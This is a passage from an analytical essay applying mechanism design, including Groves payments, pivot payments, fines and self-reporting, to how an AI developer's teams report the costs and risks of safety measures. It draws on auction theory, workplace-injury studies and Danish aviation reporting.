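The divisional score that Groves and Loeb proposed avoids part of this problem, because it counts the cost and the transfer in the same points. If managers care only about their scores, a point can be worth almost no money, but they probably care about other things too. In the earlier example, A's manager scored −30 if the monitor went ahead and −40 for blocking it. If a point adds $100 to the manager's bonus, honesty earns the manager $1,000 more than blocking the monitor. A manager who would give up more than that to launch on time will block it. Groves expected larger rewards to motivate people more strongly, but noted that economic theory usually assumes a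 producer will "leap" at an extra penny.

The scheme would fail if points counted towards promotion instead, because promotions are scarce and managers would care how their scores compare with everyone else's. Under the subsidy version, if A reports 39 instead of 30, the monitor still goes ahead and A's transfer is still 40, but B and C each get 9 less, so lying moves A up the ranking without lowering its own score.

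### A risk owner who misstates the reports

A's transfer depends on what B and C reported, and A may never see those figures. The risk owner can exploit this. It tells each team that the others reported higher costs than they did:

| Team | Its report | What the others reported | Subsidy owed | What the risk owner says they reported | Subsidy paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
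| B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

The bill falls from 120 to 90, and no team can detect the lie from its own payment. But once the teams suspect it, they are in effect being paid what they claim, so they have a reason to inflate their claims. The risk owner could also save money by lowering H from 100 to 91 after reading the reports, so it has to commit to H before reading them.

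Pivot payments are even easier to abuse. If each team's cost is 60, no single team changes the decision, so none owes anything. But the risk owner could falsely tell each team that the other two reported a combined cost of only 41, and charge it 59, for a total of 177 from the three teams.

Akbarpour and Li studied this kind of cheating in *Credible Auctions* (2020). Some ways of breaking the rules are safe for the auctioneer because everything each bidder sees could have an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't profit from any of these. A second-price auction isn't credible, because the auctioneer can exaggerate the second-highest bid. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who received high bids by post from an elderly, trusting customer and charged him his full bid on every lot. Vickrey had already seen that a second-price auction needs arrangements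 to keep the auctioneer from cheating.

A risk owner who also runs research or product, as under the EU Code, would be tempted to cheat, because any savings might go into that executive's own budget.

The wish to pay less for information can also distort the decision. *Organizational Structures and Manipulable Aggregate Information* (Celik, Shin and Strausz, 2017) models a firm in which two subunits privately report their costs and top management announces only the combined result. To pay the subunits less for their information, management plans a smaller project when costs are high.

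Suppose each unit of work costs an efficient subunit 1 and an inefficient one 2, with equal odds, and a project of size *q* is worth 24√*q*. Their formulas then give a size of 4 if both subunits are inefficient and 9 if only one is. When both are inefficient, management earns 48 − 16 = 32 if it announces this honestly. If it instead announces that one of them is efficient, it gets the project of size 9 and earns 72 − 36 = 36. Each subunit knows that it is inefficient, so it assumes the other is the efficient one.

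Celik and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Use the same project size in both cases.** Management then gains nothing by lying, but it also stops using some of what it has learned. In this example, the best common size is about 6.6.
- **Have one subunit collect the other's report and pass on the total.** Management can no longer misstate the total unnoticed, but the subunit in the middle knows more and has to be paid more to be honest. The published version, Celik, Shin and Strausz (2023), in *Aggregate Information and Organizational Structures*, finds that this is the better arrangement when subunits are likely to be efficient.
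- **Let the subunits talk freely.** They can then catch management lying, but they can also agree on what to report. In the model, management does better by restricting communication.

These subunits don't receive Groves payments, but the first remedy suggests that, in general, keeping the payer honest may require the developer to make less use of the reports. The developer can avoid this by publishing every report after the decision, so that each team can recalculate its own transfer. But publication also shows the teams exactly how much room they had to exaggerate, and makes it easier for them to coordinate next time.

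Having internal audit collect the reports and calculate the transfers may work better. The risk owner would learn only whether the measure passed and what the total bill was. But the auditors work for the same company, so the teams have to trust that nobody will pressure the auditors.

For a job that only one team needs to do, the risk owner can use an open auction instead of sealed reports. The price for running a test starts high and falls until only one team remains. If teams A, B and C have costs of 30, 40 and 20, B drops out at 40 and A at 30, so C gets the job for 30. If the risk owner pretends that A is still in and keeps lowering the price, C may drop out too, and nobody will run the test. Akbarpour and Li proved that the ordinary ascending auction, with a suitable minimum price, is both credible and strategy-proof (honesty is a dominant strategy). Their result covers the sale of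 an item and doesn't extend to a shared measure such as the monitor.

### Using this quarter's report against the team

A risk owner can pay every transfer correctly and still punish a team later for reporting honestly. If A reports that the monitor costs it only 30, the risk owner may conclude that A has slack and cut its budget next quarter. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Akbarpour and Li consider an auctioneer's promises about a single auction, which they distinguish from the problem of a seller who can't commit to the rules of future auctions.

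Suppose A's cost is 30 in both quarters, and the other teams' reports total between 50 and 70, with every total equally likely. In the first quarter, the risk owner pays the Groves subsidy. In the second, it offers A the amount A reported in the first.

If A is honest, it gains 10 on average in the first quarter and nothing in the second. Suppose it reports 34 instead. In the first quarter, this stops the monitor one time in five. When that happens, A misses a gain of 2 on average, so the lie costs it 0.4 on average overall. In the second quarter, the risk owner offers 34, and the monitor goes ahead four times in five. A gains 4 each time it does, or 3.2 on average.

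A loses little by exaggerating slightly, because a small exaggeration changes the decision only when A would have gained little from the monitor. Even a modest future penalty for honesty could therefore outweigh the incentive that Groves payments give A to report truthfully.

The risk owner could promise not to use the reports when setting budgets, or fix each team's allowance for several years. But the promise may not outlast a reorganisation or a new chief executive, and teams may doubt it from the start. The promise is more convincing if internal audit holds the reports and the people who set budgets never see them. But the developer would then plan its safety work less well, because it wouldn't know which teams could do it cheaply. It can avoid this problem by basing team A's allowance on what similar teams report, if there are any.

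The ratchet also matters less when costs change as fast as OpenAI's spending on AI agents has, because a risk owner learns little about next quarter's costs from last quarter's report.

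## When a team also knows how large the risk is

The risk owner should fix H before reading the cost reports. But H usually comes from tests on the model, and the people best placed to run them may work for a team that the decision affects. Suppose team C, the product team, runs the evaluation that estimates H, which is really 100. Private costs are still 30 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, and every team reports its cost honestly. C can still choose what to say about H:

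| C's estimate of H | Does the monitor go ahead? | C's payoff with subsidies | C's payoff with pivot payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | No | 0 | −10 |
| 100 | Yes | 10 | −20 |
| 130 | Yes | 40 | −20 |

With subsidies, C wants the risk to look large. If C estimates H at 130, its subsidy rises from 30 to 60. The other two teams' subsidies also rise by 30 each, so the developer's bill goes from 120 to 210. With pivot payments, C instead wants the risk to look small, because any estimate of 70 or less spares it both the work and the charge for stopping the monitor.

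The table would be the same if H were really 80, because C's payoff depends only on what C says about H. The monitor would then cost 10 more than it was worth, but C could get it approved by claiming 100, and would gain 10 from the subsidy.

Groves payments make a team honest about its own cost because a false figure can only lead to a worse decision for that team. But H is what the monitor is worth to everyone else, so C loses nothing when the figure for H is wrong.

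Groves's 1973 model excludes this situation by assuming that the head and each manager observe only the conditions of their own part of the organisation, and that these conditions are statistically independent. Groves explained that without this assumption, a manager could learn more from a colleague's message, relayed by the head, than the head had learned from it. C's evaluation violates the assumption because it gives C information about the head's own payoff.

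### Why no formula based on reports will work

A cleverer formula won't solve the problem if it uses only what the teams report. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved several impossibility results for decisions in which one person's information matters to others. The one closest to C's case has four conditions:

1. Preferences are quasi-linear.
2. Each participant's private information is statistically independent of everyone else's.
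3. At least one participant has information that affects others but not itself, as well as private information about its own payoff.
4. The right decision depends on what the other participants know, so the measure is neither always worth having nor never worth having.

When a team also knows how large the risk is, no mechanism can always reach the right decision, even if honesty has to be a team's best choice only when the other teams are honest. Letting the developer run a deficit doesn't help, because Jehiel and Moldovanu's result holds even with no limit on the budget.

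C privately knows both its cost and H, but the risk owner can influence C only through the extra transfer C gets if the monitor goes ahead. C compares that transfer with its cost. If its cost is 20, it makes the same choice whether H is 100 or 80, although the developer wants the monitor only when H is 100.

The result holds even if one participant's information matters only slightly to another. But it rules out only mechanisms that are right every time. When the information matters so little, a mechanism's mistakes may be small or rare.

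The problem is nearly as bad when C's information also affects C. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that if the risk owner chooses between several measures and C knows one fact about each, C's share of each fact's total effect must be exactly the same for every measure. That would be a coincidence unless everyone cares only about their own information or each fact affects everyone equally.

Payments can work in more cases if C knows only one fact and it determines both H and C's cost. Suppose A and B report costs totalling 70, and C knows whether the model is dangerous (H = 100) or fairly safe (H = 80). If the monitor costs C 25 with a dangerous model and 15 with a safe one, the developer wants it only for the dangerous model. C must be paid at least 25 to accept the monitor for a dangerous model, but for 25 it would also call a safe model dangerous. If the costs are the other way round, perhaps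 because customers of a dangerous product would demand some monitoring anyway, a transfer of 20 works, because C accepts the monitor when it costs 15 and refuses when it costs 25. In general, whatever makes the developer want the monitor must also make C more willing to accept it.

### Settling up after the true figure is known

The risk owner can do better by waiting. Suppose H is 80, C claims 100, and the monitor goes ahead. A year later the developer learns that H was 80, and pays C on that basis:

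| | C's transfer | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on C's estimate of 100 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 10 |
| Payment on the later figure of 80 | 80 − 70 = 10 | −10 |

C now loses 10 by exaggerating, while an honest estimate would have left it at zero. If H is really 100, C gains nothing by claiming 130, because its transfer will be 30 either way.

The risk owner can still pay A and B immediately, using C's estimate. Neither can influence that estimate, so honesty remains a dominant strategy for all three teams. However, C could raise A's and B's subsidies at no cost to itself by overstating the risk. Paying everyone based on the later figure would prevent this, but A's best report would then depend on whether C was honest. If C claims 100 when H is 80, A receives only 20 for work that costs it 30. If A suspected this, it would want to report 50 to stop the monitor.

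*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) gets around the impossibility results by delaying payment. Those results assume that payments are final before people can observe how the decision turned out for them. In Mezzetti's mechanism, participants first report what they know, and the organisation decides. Once they have seen what the decision was worth to them, they report that too, and each receives a payment based on what the others report.

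*A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* points out a weakness in the second round. People's payments don't depend on their own second report, so they have no reason either to lie or to be truthful. For example, the security team's report of how much trouble the monitor saved it sets C's payment, but the security team may not bother to get that figure right. The paper proposes a modified mechanism that makes truthfulness strictly better in the second round. But this mechanism loses subgame perfection, the assurance that people would still want to follow the plan at every later point, including after somebody has departed from it.

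Profit sharing also uses the realised result. In Groves's paper it doesn't need the independence condition, because a manager who receives a share of the actual total wants the head to have accurate information about everything. If C received a third of the net benefit, it would bear a third of the loss of 10 that its false claim of 100 causes the developer. But the developer still has to measure every team's costs, and honesty is still only a Nash equilibrium.

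### Teams that know how likely they are to fail

A team may also know how likely its own safety work is to fail. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) considers agents who privately know both what a task would cost them and their chance of completing it. If the organiser pays a fixed sum for success and the work costs nothing, every agent claims to be certain of success. Ordinary Groves payments have the same flaw, because each agent's payment is calculated partly from the chance that agent claims.

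Their solution is to pay on the outcome. In one of their examples, a task is worth 210 if it succeeds:

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 105 − 30 = 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 210 − 100 = 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 189 − 60 = 129 |

Agent 3 gets the job. Without it, agent 2 would have produced an expected benefit of 110, so agent 3 receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. On average it gains 19, which is how much better it is than agent 2. If agent 1 won the job by claiming to be certain of success, it would receive 81 for success and pay 129 for failure. Since it fails half the time and the job costs it 30, it would lose 54 on average.

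Honesty is a dominant strategy here, and it remains one with several tasks if the tasks are independent. But even an honest agent 3 pays 110 one time in ten. Porter and colleagues could protect agents from such losses only by adding very large payments. They wrote that they "do not know how to deal with" the issue of limiting the risk.

The monitor is harder because it needs work from all three teams. If two pieces of work are worth something only together, each agent can demand nearly the whole value, and the organiser may have to pay almost twice what the result is worth. If one agent also can't start until another has finished, no mechanism can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose efficiently and leave every honest agent with an expected gain. Porter and colleagues therefore settle for a mechanism in which honesty is each agent's best choice if the others are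 honest too. If the organiser can verify costs afterwards, another version pays compensation plus a small bonus and leaves the organiser with almost all of the expected benefit.

According to *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2016), payment on outcomes works in general if and only if everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 20% chance of failure as exactly twice as bad as a 10% chance. That assumption may be reasonable for a bug in a filter, but it is much less reasonable for a failure that could ruin the company or for a team facing a fine larger than its budget.

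### What the later figure must be like

The analysis so far assumes that the developer learns H exactly. In practice, it estimates H from incidents, blocked requests or further tests. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies mechanisms that add such an estimate to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves formula. The paper proves that in its setting, too, reports alone can't lead to efficient decisions when participants have several kinds of private information.

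The 2025 revision by Bergemann and colleagues gives the conditions under which the added data solves the problem. The decision is exactly right if the data fully reveals the truth, or if the estimate is right on average and everyone's payoff is a linear function of it. If the estimate only approaches the truth as data accumulates, the decision approaches the right one. In each case, honesty is a participant's best choice only if the others are honest.

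An estimate that is right on average can be very noisy. Suppose H is 80, but the later estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 160. If C has falsely claimed 100, its transfer is either −70 or 90, for an average of 10. C still loses 10 on average, as it would with perfect information.

A biased estimate does more damage than a noisy one. If the later estimate is always 20 too high, C receives 30 for a monitor that the developer should have rejected, so C again profits by lying. If the estimate is always 20 too low, C receives only 10 when H is really 100. The work costs C 20, so it would rather understate the risk and stop the monitor.

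Noise also becomes a problem if the developer promises never to charge C. The transfer of −70 becomes zero, so C receives either 0 or 90, an average of 45. After its cost of 20, C gains an average of 25 by exaggerating. Its payoff is no longer linear in the estimate, because C is still paid when the error is in its favor, but the developer bears the loss when it isn't.

### Harms that may never happen

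For the harms that worry risk owners most, the later figure is extremely noisy. An H of 100 could represent a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 billion, or 10,000 in the units used here. An H of 80 would then mean a 0.8% chance. The probability of no disaster in ten years would be about 90% if H were 100 and 92% if it were 80, so a decade without one would be almost no help in telling which estimate was right. With at most one disaster each year, it would take roughly 10,000 years of records to distinguish the two reliably.

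In principle, the risk owner could still base C's payments on what happens each year. Suppose the monitor reliably records any attempt that would have caused the disaster. In a year with such an attempt, C would receive 10,000 − 70 = 9,930, or $993 million. In every other year, C would pay $7 million. These payments would average out to the right amount, but an honest C would probably pay for decades before receiving anything, and then receive more than any developer would want to give a product team. If the developer waived the charges, C would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

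Bergemann and colleagues apply their mechanisms to online advertising and AI shopping assistants, where users' behaviour quickly shows whether a recommendation was good. Some safety measures also produce feedback quickly. A fraud filter may block thousands of requests a week, and the developer can investigate a sample of them. For these measures, the risk owner could settle the payments within a quarter.

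For rarer harms, the developer can split H into a part that shows up quickly and a part that doesn't. Suppose C predicts 200 serious attempts at misuse a year, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the $1 billion disaster without the monitor. H is then 100. If the monitor records only 160 attempts, the later H is 80 and C's exaggeration costs it 10. Chance alone would typically move a count of around 160 by about 13, which changes H by only about 6.

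But we can't check the 1 in 20,000 figure against the count of attempts. If the real chance is 1 in 2,000, H is ten times larger, and no payment based on the count will reveal the error. The risk owner needs to get that part of the estimate from someone who gains nothing from a higher or lower figure. The count is also useful only if C can't change it, but C may run the system that records the attempts.

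If the wait is long, C will also discount the final payment, because its staff may have left or the developer may have reorganised the team by the time it is due. The version of the payments also affects what the developer must learn. Subsidies need settling only if the monitor goes ahead, whereas under pivot payments C may owe money for stopping the monitor, and the amount depends on what the monitor would have prevented if it had been installed.

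### Giving the estimate to another unit

The EU Code already assigns risk assessment to an executive with no responsibility for research or product. This arrangement avoids the third condition of the impossibility result. An evaluation unit has nothing to gain from misstating H if it bears no cost from the monitor and its budget is the same whatever the risk owner decides, so the risk owner can ask it for H. If C can't influence the unit's estimate, reporting its costs honestly is again a dominant strategy for C.

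The arrangement also works for harms that may never occur, because the risk owner doesn't have to wait for an outcome. This makes it the more practical remedy for severe risks, though it also has problems.

The unit has no reason to lie, but its fixed budget gives it no reason to work hard either. The unit may still have a stake in what it finds. It may get more staff next year if it finds large risks, or it may learn to find small ones if it answers to an executive eager to launch.

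C will often know more than the unit about how customers use the product. Suppose the unit estimates H at 100, but C has evidence that it is 80. With subsidies, C gains 10 by withholding that evidence. If the unit instead estimates 80 and C has evidence for 100, C gains 10 by sharing it. So C will share evidence that would raise the unit's estimate and withhold evidence that would lower it. Pivot payments would give C the opposite incentive. The unit therefore needs its own access to the model and the usage data.

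The risk owner could also compare two estimates. Jehiel and Moldovanu assume that participants' information is independent, but two teams testing the same model should often reach similar results. Suppose H is either 80 or 100, C knows which, and a second team tests the model. C must bet that the second result will match its own, whatever happens to the monitor. To cancel a gain of 10 from lying, the bet has to be this large:

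| How often the second test is right | Smallest bet that removes C's gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.25 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 51% | 250 |

Jehiel and Moldovanu note that schemes of this kind may need payments that grow without limit as the correlation between participants' information shrinks. The bet also relies on the second team being honest. Tests for rare abilities are likely to be near the bottom of the table.

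The task is easier when many teams have evidence. If the risk owner averages ten estimates, C's claim of 130 raises H from 100 to only 103, so a small reward for accuracy could offset what C gains from the claim. McLean and Postlewaite, in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, study participants who are "informationally small", meaning roughly that each adds little to what the others already know. Their mechanism first collects and shares the information that matters to everyone, then uses ordinary Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments to learn each participant's own values. A risk owner could settle on H and publish it before asking teams for their costs. But if only one team has tested the model for a dangerous ability, that team isn't informationally small.

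Payment on outcomes also restricts how the risk owner can combine opinions. Zhao and colleagues consider tasks whose chance of success depends on several agents' private opinions, and prove that such payment works only if the combined figure is linear in each opinion. A weighted average meets this condition, but a cautious rule that always takes the most pessimistic opinion does not.

Even a well-run evaluation unit can't estimate a risk it hasn't thought of. A product engineer might notice that customers can combine two harmless features to get around a filter, a possibility nobody has included in H. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves formula with a term that gives people a reason to raise such possibilities. Participants can revise their reports after learning what others have pointed out, and the process takes at most three stages. The engineer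 would then have a reason to mention the two features, but someone would still have to estimate how much harm they could do together.

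## When teams report their own incidents

Once a safety measure is running, the risk owner learns how well it works partly from incidents, meaning events in which a model or system caused or nearly caused harm. The first people to notice an incident often belong to a team that would have to pay for it, and a risk owner who charges teams for harm will often have to rely on an incident log that the teams fill in themselves. Dasgupta and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the regulator can monitor pollution "costlessly".

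If the risk owner applies the pollution tax to that log, each team's tax includes all the recorded harm. An incident with a harm of 60, or $6 million, adds 60 to the tax of each of the three teams, whoever caused it. If only team A notices the incident and it keeps quiet, it saves 60. B and C also save 60 each, for a total of 180, so they would also rather A kept quiet.

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy doesn't cover this case, because an incident report raises A's tax no matter what the risk owner decides.

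Hidden incidents can also lead teams to misreport their costs. If the log is complete, A expects to pay 100 in tax without the monitor. With the monitor, A pays 60 for B's and C's costs and bears its own cost of 30, so it is 10 better off. But if only a fifth of the harm is logged, A expects to pay 20 without the monitor. A is then 70 better off without the monitor, so it will report a cost high enough to stop it. A subsidy based on a fixed H avoids this, because A receives 40 for the monitor regardless of what is logged. If the subsidy instead depends on a later count of attempts at misuse, teams gain by recording too many.

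### How large a fine it takes

The risk owner can fine teams for hiding incidents. A team that reports an incident pays the harm, *d*. If the team hides the incident, the risk owner discovers it with probability *q*, and the team then pays *d* plus a fine, *F*.

1. If the team reports the incident, it pays *d*.
2. If it hides the incident, it pays *q*(*d* + *F*) on average.
3. Reporting is at least as cheap if *d* ≤ *q*(*d* + *F*), which means *F* ≥ *d*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

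For an incident with a harm of 60 and a 20% chance of discovery, the fine has to be at least 240. A team that hides the incident and gets caught then pays 300, or $30 million, for an event that did $6 million of harm. The fine rises quickly as discovery becomes less likely:

| Chance of discovery | Smallest fine that makes A report | Total A pays if caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 120 |
| 20% | 240 | 300 |
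| 10% | 540 | 600 |
| 5% | 1,140 | 1,200 |

These figures are for a team that decides alone. If all three teams agree to keep quiet and only A would be fined, the fine has to be 720 to outweigh what they save together.

The condition in step 3 comes from an economic model of law enforcement in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In the model, people may do something harmful and then choose whether to report it. They report it if the penalty for reporting is no larger than the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

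Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why people still keep quiet in practice. The penalty for owning up may be too close to the penalty for getting caught. People may underestimate their chance of getting caught, or not realise that what they did counts as a violation. And some people know that they in particular are unlikely to get caught.

The last reason is a problem for a risk owner who sets one fine for everyone. Suppose the average chance of discovery is 20%, but A knows that the logs barely cover its system and puts its own chance at 5%. A fine of 240 won't make A report, because that would take a fine of 1,140. The incidents that stay hidden will therefore tend to be the ones the developer is least likely to find by itself.

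As with fines for skipped work, a mistaken finding can badly harm an innocent team. In the model, a well-designed scheme leads every guilty person to confess, so the only people penalized for concealment are innocent. At an AI developer, they might include a team that honestly failed to notice the incident.

### Why a higher charge can backfire

Charging teams for harm gives them reason to prevent it and to hide it, and a higher charge strengthens both reasons. Suppose A can't pay a fine of more than 100, and the chance of discovery is still 20%. A could also spend 6 on extra testing, which would cut the chance of an incident from 30% to 10%.

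| Charge for a reported incident | Average cost of hiding it | What A does after an incident | What the testing saves A | Does A do the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | Reports it | 4 | No |
| 60 | 32 | Hides it | 6.4 | Yes |
| 120 | 44 | Hides it | 8.8 | Yes |

A takes more care as the charge rises, even if it plans to hide any incident, because it will sometimes get caught. But with a fine of 100, A stops reporting incidents once the charge passes 25, and the testing isn't worthwhile for A until the charge reaches 50, so no charge leads A both to test and to report.

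When A hides an incident, the developer loses the chance to limit the damage, and other teams can't look for the same flaw in their own systems. The log also becomes harder to interpret. If the risk owner raises the charge and recorded incidents halve, the teams may have become more careful, more secretive or both.

### Evidence from workplace injuries

Employers have long faced the same problem with injuries at work. Kyung, Lee and colleagues reviewed 20 US studies in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (2023). Depending on the study, between 20% and 91% of workers with a work-related injury or illness had not reported it to managers or claimed workers' compensation.

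The range is so wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 91% refers to nursing-home workers with lower back pain who didn't claim compensation, and the 20% to carpenters who hadn't told their employer about an injury. People report serious injuries more often. In a study of Michigan workers with strain injuries, 74% made no claim, compared with 25% of those who had missed more than seven days of work in a row.

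Workers commonly said they hadn't reported an injury because they feared the consequences, found the process too much trouble, thought the injury was minor or didn't know how to report it. Lower penalties would help only with the fear of consequences. Almost all the studies were one-off surveys that relied on workers' memories, so they are better evidence that underreporting is common than of what causes it.

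Morantz and Mas (2008), in *Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?*, have stronger causal evidence. They studied a large retail chain that began testing employees for drugs when they reported an accident. An employee who wanted to avoid the test could be more careful or keep quiet about accidents, and a team that has to pay for incidents faces the same choice. The chain introduced the tests in 17 of the 44 districts in the study, so Morantz and Mas could compare changes there with changes elsewhere.

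After testing began, compensation claims fell by about 12%, and reports of injuries that needed only first aid fell by about 18%. Claims for lost wages fell clearly only when the count included injuries that build up over time. This suggests some concealment, because a worker can hide a cut more easily than a broken leg. But the tests may also have prevented some minor accidents, and Morantz and Mas call their evidence of concealment "circumstantial".

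Punishing workers for the injury itself may have a larger effect. In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices in three training programmes. Where employers disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24% of apprentices said that workers on their site reported injuries all or most of the time, compared with 48% elsewhere. Only about 70 apprentices worked at sites with such discipline, and those sites may have discouraged reporting in other ways too.

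In the same survey, reporting was about a quarter more common at sites that rewarded individuals or groups for having few injuries, even though such rewards give people a reason to keep quiet. Employers who offered rewards were also more likely to coach workers on safety, which may explain the difference. Still, one apprentice described the pressure that the theory predicts: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days."

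The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined such bonuses in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The report begins with BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion in 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had linked workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

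GAO found little research on whether such bonuses cause concealment. Of the 26 studies of workplace safety it reviewed, only two tested whether incentives affect reporting. Neither found an effect, but only one, a survey of nurses, looked at rewards for low injury rates, while the other looked at rewards for safe behaviour. Both measured what workers thought about reporting, not how often they reported.

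Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed still expected rewards for low injury rates to discourage reporting, especially when one injury costs a whole team its reward. The pollution tax has a similar feature, since every team pays for each recorded incident. GAO estimated that in 2010, 22% of US manufacturers rewarded low injury rates. Among manufacturers that did contract work, the share was 38% for those whose potential customers had asked for their injury rates and 13% for the rest. An AI developer whose customers ask for incident counts could face similar pressure to keep the counts low.

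How managers treat people who report injuries also seems to affect reporting rates. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites a study by Probst and colleagues in which 81% of injuries went unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% at those with a good one. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* found that underreporting was 56% more common among nurses who had only a vague idea of the reporting procedure, or none. A risk owner can easily fix that by telling engineers exactly what counts as an incident and where to report it.

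These studies suggest that people at AI developers would hide some incidents, but they don't show how many. An injured worker has a personal reason to report, since a report can bring medical care and compensation. An engineer whose model harms a stranger gets nothing comparable from reporting, so concealment could be more common. On the other hand, a skilled engineer can probably find another job more easily than an apprentice carpenter can, and a model's outputs, unlike a sprained back, often leave records. None of the studies involved charges anywhere near $6 million.

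### Charging less for a report

If A can't pay a fine of 240, the risk owner can instead charge less for reported incidents. With a fine of 100, hiding an incident costs A 32 on average. The risk owner can therefore charge A 32 if A reports the incident and 160 if someone else discovers it.

Kaplow and Shavell prove that this kind of discount can match the deterrent effect of any scheme without self-reporting, at a lower cost. An offender pays the same on average as before, so the same people offend, but the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a large penalty. Kaplow and Shavell think the law often offers too small a discount, and note that employers can use the same approach with staff who admit to theft or drug use.

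The discount should shrink as the evidence builds. On the first day, when the chance of discovery is 20%, a charge of 32 is low enough for A to report the incident. Once a customer has complained and the chance of discovery is 70%, hiding the incident would cost A 112 on average, so the risk owner can charge the full 60 and still expect a report.

The drawback is that A now pays only 32 for a harm of 60. A still gains from the extra testing, which costs 6 and saves it 6.4. But if the testing cost 10, A would skip it, even though it would save the developer 12. The discount also distorts the cost reports if the risk owner uses the pollution tax. A would expect to pay about 53 without the monitor and 60 plus its own cost with it, so A would again try to block the monitor.

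Handling reports also takes time, which matters most for small incidents. Kaplow and Shavell point out that collecting penalties from everyone who confesses to a minor harm may not be worthwhile. A risk owner could reasonably set a threshold and charge teams nothing for reported incidents below it.

### Reporting without penalties in Danish aviation

The risk owner could go further and charge nothing for any report. Denmark introduced this approach in aviation in 2001, after problems with its earlier reporting system. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports it had received. According to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007), airlines protested, the accident investigation board stopped sending the authority extra information, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

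In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law, and Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes the new system:

- **Reporting is mandatory.** Failing to report an event is illegal.
- **Reports are confidential.** The authority may use them only for safety analysis and would break the law by disclosing them.
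- **Reporters are safe from prosecution.** Nobody can prosecute people on the basis of the reports they file.

Over the next two years, reports about flight operations rose more than 75% compared with the old system, which had not protected pilots from disclosure or prosecution. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About a quarter came from air traffic control, and many of these described events that nobody had previously reported. The reports included many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authority and air traffic services acted on the problem.

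The figures come from the agency that runs the system, and there was no comparison group. The duty to report began at the same time as the two protections, so we can't tell how much each contributed. We can learn more about confidentiality from the fall after 1997, because people stopped reporting after the authority had to disclose what they wrote. We can't tell from either change whether flying became safer.

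A developer would find it hard to copy the Danish system in full. Danish law prohibits the authority from disclosing reports, but a risk owner can't promise engineers that a court or regulator will never see their reports. The risk owner can promise not to use a report against the team that filed it, although teams may doubt this if the risk owner also sets their budgets.

The Danish system covers only events less serious than an accident or a formal "aircraft incident". A developer could similarly waive charges for near misses but keep charging for actual harm. A team would then have a reason to describe a harmful event as a near miss, but the developer would at least hear about the event and could check the team's description.

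Removing the charge also removes a reason to take care. If team A pays nothing for incidents, it saves nothing by spending 6 on extra testing, even though the testing would prevent expected harm of 12. A pilot, by contrast, has a strong motive to fly safely even if nobody punishes mistakes.

### Charging for risk instead of incidents

The risk owner can restore A's reason to take care by charging A for the expected harm. In the example, an incident with a harm of 60 has a 30% chance of happening without the extra testing and 10% with it. The risk owner charges A 18 if it skips the testing and 6 if it does the testing, whether or not an incident follows. The testing costs A 6 but lowers its charge by 12, and reporting an incident costs it nothing.

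In the monitor example, this approach restores the Groves payment with a fixed H. A pays 100 without the monitor and 60 with it, whatever is in the log, so A again has reason to report its cost honestly. But the risk owner has to verify that A did the work and get a fair estimate of the risk from someone other than A.

A charge for expected harm also rewards only the precautions that the risk owner can see. Suppose an engineer on team A notices that a model behaves oddly late in long conversations and spends a week fixing it. If A is charged for incidents, it benefits from the fix because it will have fewer incidents. If the charge instead depends on a list of approved precautions, A gains nothing unless somebody adds the fix to the list.

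Incidents will still affect A's charges if the risk owner uses them to update its estimates. If A reports an incident and the risk owner raises the estimated chance of another from 10% to 15%, A's quarterly charge rises from 6 to 9. Over two years this costs A 24, which is less than 60 but still a reason not to report. The risk owner could pool the evidence from ten similar teams, so that each team's report has only a tenth of the effect on its own charge. The other nine teams would then also pay slightly more whenever A reported an incident.

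### Paying for reports

Teams could also be paid to report incidents. If A has to pay 60 for an incident, there is no fine for hiding it and the chance of discovery is 20%, A expects to pay 12 by hiding it, so the payment for reporting has to be at least 48. But a payment of 48 has the same effect as cutting the charge to 12, so it weakens A's reason to take care just as much.

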